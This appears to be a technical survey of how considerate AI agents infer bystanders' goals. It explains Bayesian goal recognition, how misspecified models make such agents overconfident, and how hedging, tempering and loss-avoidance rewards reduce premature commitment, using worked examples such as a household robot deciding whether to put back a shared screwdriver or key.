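# Overconfident goal inference and premature commitment in agents that consider others

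## Agents that take account of others and have to guess their goals

Considerate agents are AI systems, such as household robots or software assistants, that pursue their own tasks while giving weight to how their actions affect bystanders. Bystanders are people or other agents who share the environment but did not set the task. They seldom say what they want, so a considerate agent has to infer their goals from what they do. The usual inference methods can leave the agent almost certain of a goal that the bystander does not have. If the agent acts on that certainty, it may take away something the bystander needed.

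*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a home shared by several people and robots. One robot finishes a job and still has the screwdriver. This is convenient for the robot, which may want it again, but bad for anyone else whose plans require a screwdriver. The screwdriver's new location is a side effect, meaning a change that the robot's plan made but that wasn't part of its goal. Whether that change is good or bad, and so whether the robot should spend time putting the screwdriver back, depends on what the others in the house are trying to do.

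An agent cannot always avoid guessing others' goals by leaving everything as it found it. Counting changes treats a missing screwdriver and a moved cushion alike, and sometimes the agent cannot restore everything. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot truck that drives across a grid to a factory, leaking oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or a pile of wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Klassen and McIlraith calculate in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* that preserving all three goals would require cleaning four cells, but the truck can clean only three, so it has to choose which goals to preserve.

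Their scoring rule adds up the weights of all the goals that a plan puts out of reach, so lower scores are better. Each weight can be the probability that some animal will pursue that goal next. Suppose the truck gives the fountain 60%, the tree 30% and the wood 10%. A plan that keeps the tree and the fountain within reach then scores 0.1, and one that keeps the tree and the wood within reach scores 0.6. Different probabilities could reverse the choice. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to agents that learn from reward. Its method also has to be given a set of things bystanders might value, with a probability for each.

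### Bayes' rule for goals

The standard way to get them is Bayes' rule:

P(g | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | g) × P(g)

Here g is one possible goal. P(g) is the prior, the probability the agent assigns to g before it sees any behaviour. P(behaviour | g) is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour under the agent's model if g were the true goal. The left-hand side is the goal posterior, the probability of g after the observation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies prior by likelihood for every goal it considers, then divides each product by the total so that the results sum to 1. The goals it can consider make up its hypothesis space.

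The likelihood requires a theory of how people act. Most systems assume that people usually, but not always, do what serves their goal. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this assumption to steer a robot around pedestrians. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value a person with goal g can expect from taking that action in the present situation. For a shopper in a grocery store, Lu and colleagues make Q fall with the distance to the item the shopper wants and with the effort of moving. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the person follows the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best action.

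*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) presents Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decision-making, usually with a single fixed β. The value of β means little on its own, because β multiplies Q and designers choose the scale of Q. Lu and colleagues set β to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), which studies a system that shares control with its user, obtains a β of 10 from 1,968 cursor movements with known goals.

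In an invented example, the robot with the screwdriver stands in a corridor with a half-built shelf at one end and the kitchen at the other. A woman who lives in the house comes out of a door in the middle. The robot considers two goals she might have: finishing the shelf, which takes a screwdriver, or making tea, which doesn't. Because the shelf is half-built, the robot's prior is 0.6 for the shelf and 0.4 for tea. Let Q be minus the number of steps left to the goal. A step toward the goal leaves two fewer steps than a step away from it, so with β = 0.5 the step toward it is e¹ ≈ 2.72 times as probable, or 0.73 against 0.27.

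She takes a step toward the kitchen. The product is 0.73 × 0.4 = 0.292 for tea and 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.162 for the shelf. Dividing by the total gives tea a probability of 64%. Each further step that way multiplies the odds of tea by 2.72, so the probability rises to 93% after three steps and 99% after five. If the designer had set β to 2, the first step alone would have raised it to 97%.

### Where the likelihood comes from

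An agent can count the steps to each goal in a corridor, but in a furnished house or a warehouse it needs a program to work out what pursuing each goal would cost. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compute these costs with ordinary planning software. Their earlier method discarded any goal for which the observed actions did not fit an optimal plan. The 2010 method runs the planner twice per goal, once to find the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the lowest-cost plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then under that goal the observed actions are exp(−βΔ) times as probable as their absence. A detour on the way to a goal therefore makes that goal less probable but does not rule it out.

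Their test case is a walker on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. The walker doesn't take a shortest path to any of them, so the earlier method would have ruled out all six. After six moves, a route to destination A that includes the observed path has a length of about 11.2, against 8.1 for a route that doesn't. For destination C the difference is only 0.8, so C is judged more likely than A. After eleven moves, only E, the real destination, remains likely.

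Inverse planning came out of cognitive science and applies the exp(βQ) rule at each step. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) computes the expected cost of reaching each goal from each position in a maze, turns the costs into action probabilities, and applies Bayes' rule. Sixteen participants watched animated "aliens" move through mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The model's probabilities followed the ratings closely, even in subtle cases. For example, when the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, participants gave a lower rating to the goal that the gap would have led to. The version of the model that best fitted the ratings allowed the alien to change goals on the way.

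A goal recogniser's top guess can be unreliable even if its judgements match those of people in a maze. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested a recogniser whose likelihood directly modelled how the simulated agents moved. It named the right goal 34.8% of the time with half of the path visible, and 67.7% of the time with 90% visible. The low accuracy at the halfway mark is acceptable if the recogniser also reports a confidence of about 35% at that point. This agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. When a calibrated recogniser gives goals a probability of 90%, they turn out to be the true ones nine times in ten.

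### How the posterior becomes certain and wrong

Calibration depends on the model. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters describes how the data really arise, and misspecified if no setting does. In the corridor, the robot's model is misspecified if no combination of a goal on its list and a β it allows produces steps the way the woman does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats misspecification as normal, because the relationship between what people want and what they do is far too complicated for a simple formula.

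Longer observation corrects for a bad prior, but it generally doesn't remove the effect of a misspecified model, as Jewson points out. The posterior concentrates on whichever candidate fits the data best, and it becomes steadily more certain whether or not that candidate is true. The 99% probability the robot assigns to tea could be wrong in this way for at least three reasons.

**A wrong likelihood.** Suppose the woman does mean to finish the shelf but keeps the screws in a kitchen drawer. The robot gave her steps too low a probability under the shelf goal because its model assumed that someone building a shelf would walk straight to it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) allows for several ways of pursuing each goal and averages over them at every action. If the robot gave equal weight to the direct route and a route through the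 kitchen, a step toward the kitchen would have a probability of one half under the shelf goal, and her five steps would bring the probability of the tea goal to 82% instead of 99%.

Planning-based recognisers have a related weakness. Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares only the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions with the cheapest plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally cheap plans and only one contains those actions, the formula gives the probability of seeing them as a half when it should be a quarter. Such errors matter more for some models than for others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that inference which assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, whereas the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds.

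**Evidence counted too often.** Even 82% is too high, because the woman made a single decision to fetch the screws and then walked, yet the robot counts her five steps as five decisions. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) traces the problem to the Boltzmann model's assumption that each action is independent of earlier ones once the current situation is known. The model therefore predicts that someone who has taken the longer route to work four days in a row will most probably take the shorter one on the fifth. The paper studies the prediction of actions when the goal is known, but the assumption also distorts goal inference, where every step multiplies the posterior by a new factor. If the robot instead assumes that she picks one way of pursuing her goal at the start and sticks to it, the same five steps give tea a probability of only 57%.

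The sampling rate can also matter. The shared-control system adds a factor for each reading of the user's input, and that factor depends on how far the input is from the best one. Reading the input twice as often would give the same movement about twice the weight, unless somebody refitted β.

Now suppose the woman is going to the kitchen to tighten a loose cupboard handle. She needs the screwdriver, but this goal isn't on the robot's list. Bayes' rule won't reveal the omission, because it only divides 100% of the probability among the listed goals. Tea gets nearly all of it because it fits her behaviour better than the shelf does. A listed goal with a prior of zero is also missed, since its probability stays at zero whatever the robot observes. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, observe that the formal definition of the task assumes the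 true goal is among the candidates. Most recognisers also assume a complete and correct model of what actions do, according to Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*.

With the handle added to the list and priors of 0.6 for the shelf, 0.3 for tea and 0.1 for the handle, the five steps leave tea at 74%, the handle at 25% and the shelf at 1%. More steps toward the kitchen will not separate tea from the handle, because both involve the same walk. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability, and a sound posterior stays split while this remains true. The probability that the woman needs the screwdriver is now 26%, compared with 1% for the robot with the shorter list.

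### Beliefs and commitments

The robot's belief about the woman's goal has harmed nobody so far, and the next observation can change it. If she comes back down the corridor carrying a box of screws, the robot has little reason left to think her goal is tea. Lu and colleagues go further and treat a shopper's goal as something that may itself change along the way. A commitment is an action that is hard or impossible to undo. Premature commitment means taking such an action based on one inferred goal before the evidence warrants it. Leaving the screwdriver on the corridor table commits the robot to very little, while locking the screwdriver in the garage and shutting down for the night commits it to much more.

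Klassen and colleagues give an exact test for lasting loss. A bystander's goal has become unachievable if no sequence of the bystander's own actions can reach it from the state the agent leaves behind. The bystander has then lost an option, in the everyday sense of something a person can still do or achieve.

A robot with well-calibrated beliefs can still commit too early. If it locks the screwdriver away whenever it is 90% sure that nobody needs it, it will be wrong one time in ten, which may be acceptable for a screwdriver but not for medicine. A bad belief causes harm when it changes the decision. Suppose the robot values a tidy house at 1 and counts it as a loss of 20 if the woman needs the screwdriver and can't get it. At a 1% chance that she needs it, the expected loss is 0.2 and locking it away looks sensible. At 26%, the expected loss is 5.2 and the robot should leave it on the table.

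## Recognising the goals of people who do not act optimally

People pace while they talk on the phone, turn back for things they forgot, and take longer routes because they like them. Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser allows for such behaviour, since a detour lowers a goal's probability without ruling the goal out. But Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, proved that in a class of cases the recogniser's confidence counterintuitively rises as a person's movements make less sense.

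### Why pointless steps raise confidence

In an invented example, a woman crosses a warehouse floor marked out in squares, moving one square at a time north, south, east or west. Shelf A is four squares east and four north of her, and Shelf B is four west and four north. Each shelf is eight steps away, the recogniser gives them equal priors, and β is 1.

She takes one step east. The cheapest route to A that includes this step is eight steps long, and so is the cheapest route that doesn't, so the cost difference Δ is 0. For B the step is a detour, and Δ is 2. Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood is

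1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

which comes to 0.50 for A and 0.12 for B. A therefore gets a probability of 81%.

She then walks in a four-step circle back to the same square. The circle adds four steps to every route, so Δ becomes 4 for A and 6 for B. Both likelihoods fall, to 0.018 and 0.0025, but A's share of the total rises to 88%, although nothing about the circle favoured A.

The "1 +" in the formula causes this. When Δ is small, the 1 makes up much of the denominator and pulls the two likelihoods together, so A is only 4.2 times as likely as B. When Δ is large, the 1 has little effect, and the ratio approaches e² ≈ 7.4. Wasted steps increase Δ for both goals, which raises the ratio. Masters and Sardina prove that whenever one set of observations costs more than another by the same amount for all goals, the leading goal gets a higher probability after the more costly set. Any amount of waste has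 this effect, though *Expecting the unexpected*, their 2021 journal version, concedes that it may become noticeable only when behaviour is highly irrational.

Masters and Sardina worked through examples on an 11-by-11 grid with three goals. In one, a walker heads straight for goal 1, then stops partway and walks in loops. With β at 0.1, the probability of goal 1 is 42.0% when the walker first reaches the stopping point, 46.6% after one loop and 48.2% on the tenth visit. They also examined a rival formula, which scores each goal by dividing the cost of its lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations. Its probabilities increasingly favour the farthest goal as wasted steps add up.

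### Lowering confidence when behaviour is wasteful

The rival formula's ratio is still useful, because it falls whenever a person wastes effort. Masters and Sardina turn it into a rationality measure:

RM = the largest value, over all goals g, of (cost of the cheapest plan for g) / (cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the observations)

They take the largest value because someone walking straight to one shelf is wasting steps with respect to every other shelf. RM equals 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and it drops only if the behaviour is wasteful for all of them. The measure then sets β in a new formula:

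P(g | behaviour) ∝ e^(−βΔ), with β = RM^γ

The designer chooses γ, a positive number, and a higher γ makes confidence fall faster. The designer can multiply the result by priors as usual. Without the "1 +", waste that is equal for all goals no longer favours the leading goal, and the probabilities even out as β falls.

In the warehouse, with γ = 2, RM is still 8/8 = 1 after the first step east, and A's probability is 88%. After one circle, the shortest route to A consistent with the observations takes 12 steps, so RM falls to 8/12, β to 0.44 and A's probability to 71%. That probability falls to 62% after a second circle and is 54% after five, close to the prior.

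Masters and Sardina's second example is a walker who heads for goal 1 as far as point v and then zigzags through points w, x, y and z. The table shows which goal is most probable at each point. The middle column uses Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β fixed at 1, and the last uses the new formula with γ = 2.

| Point | Leading goal, fixed β | β in the new formula | Leading goal, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
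| v | goal 1, 96.9% | 1 | goal 1, 98.4% |
| w | goal 3, 98.4% | 0.226 | goal 3, 62.8% |
| x | goal 2, 60.5% | 0.172 | goal 2, 38.9% |
| y | goal 1, 99.5% | 0.153 | goal 1, 60.2% |
| z | goal 3, 60.7% | 0.072 | goal 3, 36.4% |

With the fixed formula, a robot that acts on a goal whenever its probability reaches 90% would act on goal 1 at v, goal 3 at w and goal 1 again at y. With the new formula, it would act only at v. The goals are in the same order in both columns, and Masters and Sardina prove that they always will be, so their method changes only the recogniser's confidence in each goal.

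The researchers calculated these results on paths they drew, with no human participants, and did not measure calibration. The definition of RM also leaves two gaps. First, RM detects only waste that counts against every goal on the list. The woman in the corridor is fetching screws from the kitchen, but her path would also be efficient for making tea, so RM stays at 1 and the robot is as confident as the formula allows that she is making tea.

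The other gap is that wasted steps early on lower confidence permanently. Suppose the woman in the warehouse, after her five circles, walks straight to shelf A and stops in front of it. RM is still 8/28, and the formula gives A a probability of only 66%. Masters and Sardina leave it to future work to find a way to restore confidence.

### Modelling how people plan

A lower β treats all departures from the best route as the same kind of noise, but many occur because people start moving before they have planned the whole way. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds this habit into the likelihood. It models a person as a planner that searches until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again from there.

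The recogniser keeps many guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each new step, it extends any guess whose plan has no steps left and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the step. A goal's probability is the total weight of the guesses that include it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door. On one path, the simulated person picks up a key, moves on, and then turns back for a second key needed to reach the blue gem. Eight participants in a pilot study watched and judged the person's goal every six steps. The recogniser at first gave the yellow gem the highest probability, then switched to blue when the person turned back. Its probabilities correlated almost perfectly with the participants' judgements (r = 0.99). The standard Boltzmann model did less well (r = 0.80)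 because it still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the person had turned away from it.

The Boltzmann model makes this mistake because it scores each step separately and assigns a fairly high probability to someone undoing a step by accident. A series of backward steps therefore lowers the probability of the yellow gem only a little. In the planning model, someone with a plan for the yellow gem would have carried on with it, so turning back is strong evidence of a different plan. Across all ten paths in the pilot, six of which were suboptimal or failed, the planning model's results correlated with human judgement at 0.89 and the Boltzmann model's at 0.51. The researchers had even given the Boltzmann model the observed paths in advance, so that its calculations would cover them.

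The planning model can also recognise a goal that the person has just made impossible. On another path, the person uses up a key on the nearest door and can no longer reach the blue gem, but the model still infers that the blue gem is the goal. Recognisers of Ramírez and Geffner's type cannot make this inference because they assume that goals remain achievable. This ability matters for a considerate agent because a person who is stuck may need help most.

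Eight participants is a small sample, and they could make the same mistakes as the recogniser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the recogniser on paths by five people whose goals they knew. With three quarters of the path visible, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a task of spelling words with blocks. The model places the randomness in planning rather than in each step, so a few observations can make the recogniser nearly certain of a goal. This helps if people do plan this way. The tests measured how often the top goal was right and how much probability the true goal received, but not how much probability the top goal received when it was wrong.

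### People who are learning, unaware or biased

A likelihood can leave out a person's limited knowledge as well as her limited planning. Someone in an unfamiliar kitchen opens the wrong cupboards, and a robot that assumes she knows the kitchen will look for a goal that explains those choices. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) measured how much this assumption harms inference. They simulated a person moving around a five-by-five grid with one hole and two rewards. Each reward was worth a whole number from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible combinations, each with a prior of 4%. The simulated person started out knowing nothing about the grid and learned from every trip, but the recogniser assumed that the person's behaviour never changed.

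After 181 trips, the recogniser's posterior for the true combination averaged barely above 4% over 150 runs. Inferences from single trips were worst at the beginning and improved as the person's behaviour settled, but the posterior after 181 trips still includes the early errors. Giles and Chan report only the probability of the true combination, so it is unclear how often the recogniser had become certain of a particular wrong one.

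The recogniser did much better if it knew that the person was learning, even when it had the details wrong. One test varied a number between 0 and 1 that controls how the person learns from later rewards. For a person with a value of 0.5, the true combination received at least 20% for every assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

An agent can also misjudge which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. Similarly, a considerate agent that sees someone turning a screw with a butter knife may infer that she prefers the knife, when she just doesn't know where the screwdriver is.

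Freedman and colleagues simulated this on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava, with 24 cases for each of five kinds of error. The robot tended to be overconfident when it overlooked choices the person had and underconfident when it assumed choices they didn't have, though its conclusions could still be wrong in the second case, as with the peanuts. They also measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its mistaken posterior instead of the one based on the person's real choices. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most of the mistakes did not change what the robot did.

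The exceptions came mainly from cases where the robot both overlooked some of the person's real choices and assumed a better choice that the person didn't have. Mean regret in those cases was 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7. When the robot added unavailable choices but overlooked none, the mean was 0.23 and the worst case was 1.6. In one example, the person had only bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several better ones, but not the worse route the person had rejected. It concluded that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many choices, because the robot is then less likely to make both mistakes together.

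Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose errors follow a pattern, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. They tested one bias at a time in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward settings. They scored the recogniser by log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true setting), which penalises confident mistakes far more than uncertain ones.

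A recogniser that assumed these biased people were noisily rational (the Boltzmann model) did so badly that ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior could have been better. This is stronger evidence of harmful confidence than low accuracy would be, because a recogniser can only do worse than its prior by moving probability away from the truth. In one of the grids, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see the larger one. The Boltzmann model doesn't account for short-sightedness, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

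Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model of the bias can recover much of the loss. In many cases, a recogniser that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality (the Boltzmann model). A recogniser that assumed a slightly wrong type of bias also beat the Boltzmann model. In that test, the simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while the recogniser assumed that they valued rewards less the later they came.

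Biased behaviour can reveal more about an agent's goals than rational behaviour if the recogniser models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task, far-sighted drivers merged into traffic in the same way whatever they preferred, while some short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. Only the short-sighted behaviour revealed the driver's preference.

This helps a robot that has time to learn its user's biases. It helps less with bystanders, because the robot needs information about which bias to expect. Real people also combine several biases, whereas the simulated people had one each.

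### Assuming that people want to be understood

A robot's model can also assume that people are more cooperative than they are. Masters and Sardina distinguish keyhole recognition, in which a person behaves as if nobody were watching, from intended recognition, in which the person tries to make their goal clear. People often try to make their goal clear to an assistant they are working with. A robot that expects this infers much more from the same action.

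Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculate how much more, using an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks and only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block at the side.

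A literal robot assumes that the person is simply building. For the low shape, the side is the only correct place. For the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, so a builder would choose the side half the time. The paper's first lemma gives the general result for two goals. Suppose that every action that is optimal for the first goal is also optimal for the second, that the first goal has k optimal actions and the second has m, and that the first goal's prior is b. If the person takes one of the k actions, then as the assumed rationality β grows without limit, the posterior of the first goal approaches

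m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

This is below 1 whenever the second goal has a prior above zero. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, because a perfectly rational person picks each of k equally good actions with probability 1/k.

With k = 1 and m = 2, a prior of 25% for the low shape rises to 40%. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top, completing the tall shape. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have put one at the side, also completing the tall shape. Whenever the prior for the low shape is below one third, no move by the person gets it built. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac regard this as a serious defect in a helper and address it by having the robot assume that the person is signalling.

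This robot assumes that the person predicts how a literal robot would react to each move and picks the move that brings the best reaction. Someone who wants the tall shape should then place a block on top, since that rules out the low shape. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as evidence that the person wants the low shape. As β grows, the probability of a side block under the tall shape falls from one half toward zero, and the robot's posterior for the low shape approaches 100%, whatever its prior between 0 and 1.

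The jump from 40% to 100% comes entirely from the assumption about the person's intentions. A bystander building something on her own has no reason to avoid the ambiguous move. Suppose a quarter of bystanders want the low shape, and the rest want the tall one and are equally likely to start with either block. Among those who place the first block at the side, 40% want the low shape and 60% want the tall one. A robot that treats this move as a signal will be nearly certain every time that the bystander wants the low shape, and it will be wrong 60% of the time.

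Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier research doubted the usefulness of such robots because they depend more heavily on the person meaning to teach. They answer that the robot responds more strongly to a person's actions whether or not its model is accurate, which gives the person more control over the outcome. This is a reasonable answer for users, who can learn which move leads to which result. But a bystander may not know that the robot is watching, and she cannot control it without having learned how it responds to her moves. The paper supports its case with proofs and calculations for the block example, not with tests on people.

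### Learning behaviour from examples

A recogniser can learn from recordings how people pursue a goal, instead of assuming it. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) introduces a method that does this with imitation learning, which trains a program to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. The method trains one program for each possible goal. It then compares each step a person takes with the step each program would have taken, and picks the goal whose program comes closest on average.

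The demonstrations don't have to be optimal. Elhadad and colleagues describe someone who lives southwest of a grocery store and northwest of her workplace. She could walk to the store by going east and then north, or north and then east, but she always goes north first because that route passes through a park. If she sets off east one morning, a recogniser that assumes only that she takes an efficient route assigns both destinations the same probability. One that has learned her habit infers she is going to work.

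The researchers turned this into a test on a nine-by-nine grid with two goals. They gave each method the first 20% to 40% of a path and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of a method's answers for a goal that are correct with the share of that goal's cases it finds. GRAIL scored a perfect 1, while a recogniser that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance. The simulated walker always began by going north for one goal and east for the other, so the test was easy for a method that had learned this habit.

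The results were less clear-cut when the researchers added unnecessary turns to the walker's movements and increased the number of goals to six. With 10% of the path visible, the three versions of GRAIL scored 0.42 to 0.47, and the comparison method scored 0.31. With 30% visible, GRAIL scored 0.77 to 0.84, and the comparison method scored 0.57. In a simulation of a robot arm with noisy movements, Elhadad and colleagues report gains of up to about 0.4 over a different comparison method. The trial-and-error method scored 0.80 against GRAIL's 0.66 to 0.73 when the walker took the shortest path, there were only two goals and 10% of the path was visible.

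These demonstrations all came from simulations, and the grid experiments used seven training paths and three test paths for each goal. GRAIL also needs recordings of people pursuing every goal on its list, and it always picks one of those goals. A household robot might collect such recordings of the people in its home, but it would have none of a visitor.

Elhadad and colleagues evaluated GRAIL using accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which depend only on which goal it ranks first. They did not measure calibration. GRAIL's score is an average difference between actions, not a probability, and they list calibrated probabilities as future work. A robot deciding whether to lock away a screwdriver needs such probabilities as well as a ranking.

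## A shared key and the cost of ruling out someone's need for it

A robot that is almost sure nobody needs the screwdriver still has to decide whether putting it back is worth the effort. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this kind of decision in Craft World, a grid environment modelled on Minecraft. Agents fetch wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory is locked, there is only one key, and an agent can put the key down in only two places. If an agent leaves with the key, nobody else can make a box.

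A considerate agent learns by trial and error, and the other agent, a bystander, follows a fixed policy. Each agent loses one point per step.

### Three ways to count other people's interests

The considerate agent tries to maximise a reward with two parts:

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × F(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, and F measures how good that state is for others. The weights α₁ and α₂ are caring coefficients. The experiments keep α₁ at 1, so α₂ alone sets how much others count.

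F depends on what the bystander might want. For each possible goal, a value function V gives the total reward a bystander with that goal can expect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that the bystander has that goal. The published version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) compares three definitions of F. It shows how they differ with an example in which six agents enter a grid one at a time through separate doors, and all want to play with the same doll. The first agent has to decide where to leave the doll. In the table, s₀ is the starting state.

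| Reward | F(s′) | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | As close as possible to most of the others |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among goals with P(V) > 0 | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Loss avoidance | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off |

The expected-value reward can lead the agent to sacrifice a minority even if the probabilities are right. In another of the paper's examples, five people are equally likely to be the next to collect a parcel, which requires a key to the mail room. The agent can leave the key in a nearby room that two of them can enter, in a room that four can enter, or in a distant common area open to all five. It chooses the nearby room when α₂ is 1, the room for four when α₂ is 5, and the common area when α₂ is 25.

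### The price of returning the key

In the first Craft World experiment, the bystander arrives after the considerate agent has left. When α₂ is zero, the considerate agent leaves with the key. At positive values, it returns the key on its way out. At higher values, it also carries extra wood to the factory for the bystander, but it loses 12 points by doing so, and the average reward of the two agents falls.

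The 2021 version also has an experiment in which both agents are in Craft World at the same time. The considerate agent now receives a share of the bystander's reward at every step. Alamdari and colleagues found three patterns of behaviour:

| α₂ | What the considerate agent does | Its reward | Bystander's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
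| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the bystander use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the bystander gains 90, so the behaviour changes when the agent weights the bystander's points at 1/90 of its own. Most of the 90 comes from avoiding a 100-point penalty that the bystander receives if it cannot finish its task. When the weight is above 1, the considerate agent gives up 8 points to save the bystander 8, and their combined total stays the same.

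In this experiment, the considerate agent knew the bystander's goal. According to the published version, most of its experiments also assume this certainty to keep the exposition simple. These experiments show how a considerate agent acts when its beliefs are correct, but not when they are wrong.

### Twelve observations

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the paper's numbers to an agent that is unsure whether the bystander needs the key.

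Let p be the probability that she needs it, and suppose that if she doesn't, it makes no difference to her where the key is. Returning the key costs 1 and gains her 90p on average, so the agent returns it only if

α₂ × 90p > 1

With α₂ at 1, p has to be above 1/90, or about 1.1%. This is a sensible threshold if the probability is accurate. If she needs the key on fewer than one trip in 90, returning it every time loses more than it gains.

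Suppose the agent starts at even odds and then sees her do things that are each 1.5 times as probable if she doesn't need the key as if she does, such as walking past the hammer or turning away from the wood. After eleven such observations, the odds that she doesn't need it are 86 to 1, and the agent still returns the key. The twelfth raises the odds to 130 to 1 and lowers p to 0.8%, so the agent leaves with the key. If some observations point the other way, the odds depend on the difference between the two counts.

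None of the twelve observations is strong evidence. A trip in Craft World takes about 24 steps, so all twelve could come from half of one trip. If a single decision of hers explains them all, as when the woman in the corridor went to fetch her screws, they should count as one observation. The odds would then be 1.5 to 1 and p would be 40%. The agent would save one step, at an expected loss to her of 36 points.

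Tempering makes each observation count for less by raising its likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the agent needs 23 observations, nearly a whole trip's worth, before it takes the key. A later section explains how to choose the power.

Making the agent care more is a poor substitute. The odds grow exponentially with the number of observations, so increasing α₂ from 1 to 10 only raises the number of observations needed from 12 to 17. Raising that number to 23 would require an α₂ above 83. Yet at any α₂ above 1, the agent already stands aside for a bystander who certainly needs the key.

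### What it costs to hedge

Hedging means choosing actions that remain acceptable under several possible goals. The next table applies different rules to the same case, after twelve observations and with α₂ = 1. The last column shows how much the agent loses by following each rule if the posterior was right and the bystander doesn't need the key.

| Rule | What the agent does | Cost if she doesn't need the key |
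|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Takes the key | 0 |
| Expected value, evidence tempered by half | Returns it | 1 |
| Minimum probability of 2% for every goal | Returns it | 1 |
| Worst case | Returns it | 1 |
| Loss avoidance | Takes the key | 0 |
| Waiting until her goal is clear | Stays inside with the key | 1 for each step of waiting |

One wrong departure loses as much as 90 needless returns, so under the rules that return the key, the agent accepts a small loss here to guard against a much larger one. Returning the key would lose much more if the agent had to walk 50 steps to put it back.

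If the agent never lets p fall below 2%, returning the key is always worth at least 1.8 points to the bystander, and the agent always returns it. A minimum of 1% gives no protection, because the return could then be worth only 0.9 points. The designer therefore has to know the stakes before choosing the minimum. A minimum also limits how confident the agent can be when the list of goals is long. With 40 goals and a minimum of 2% each, no goal can have a probability above 22%, even if the evidence for it is overwhelming. Goals that aren't on the list get no minimum.

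Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study a more elaborate way of spreading probability out. They consider a robot with two conflicting sources of evidence. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. At least one of the robot's two confident inferences must be wrong, and the robot can't tell which. They propose that it fall back on a distribution that covers more possibilities than the two original conclusions.

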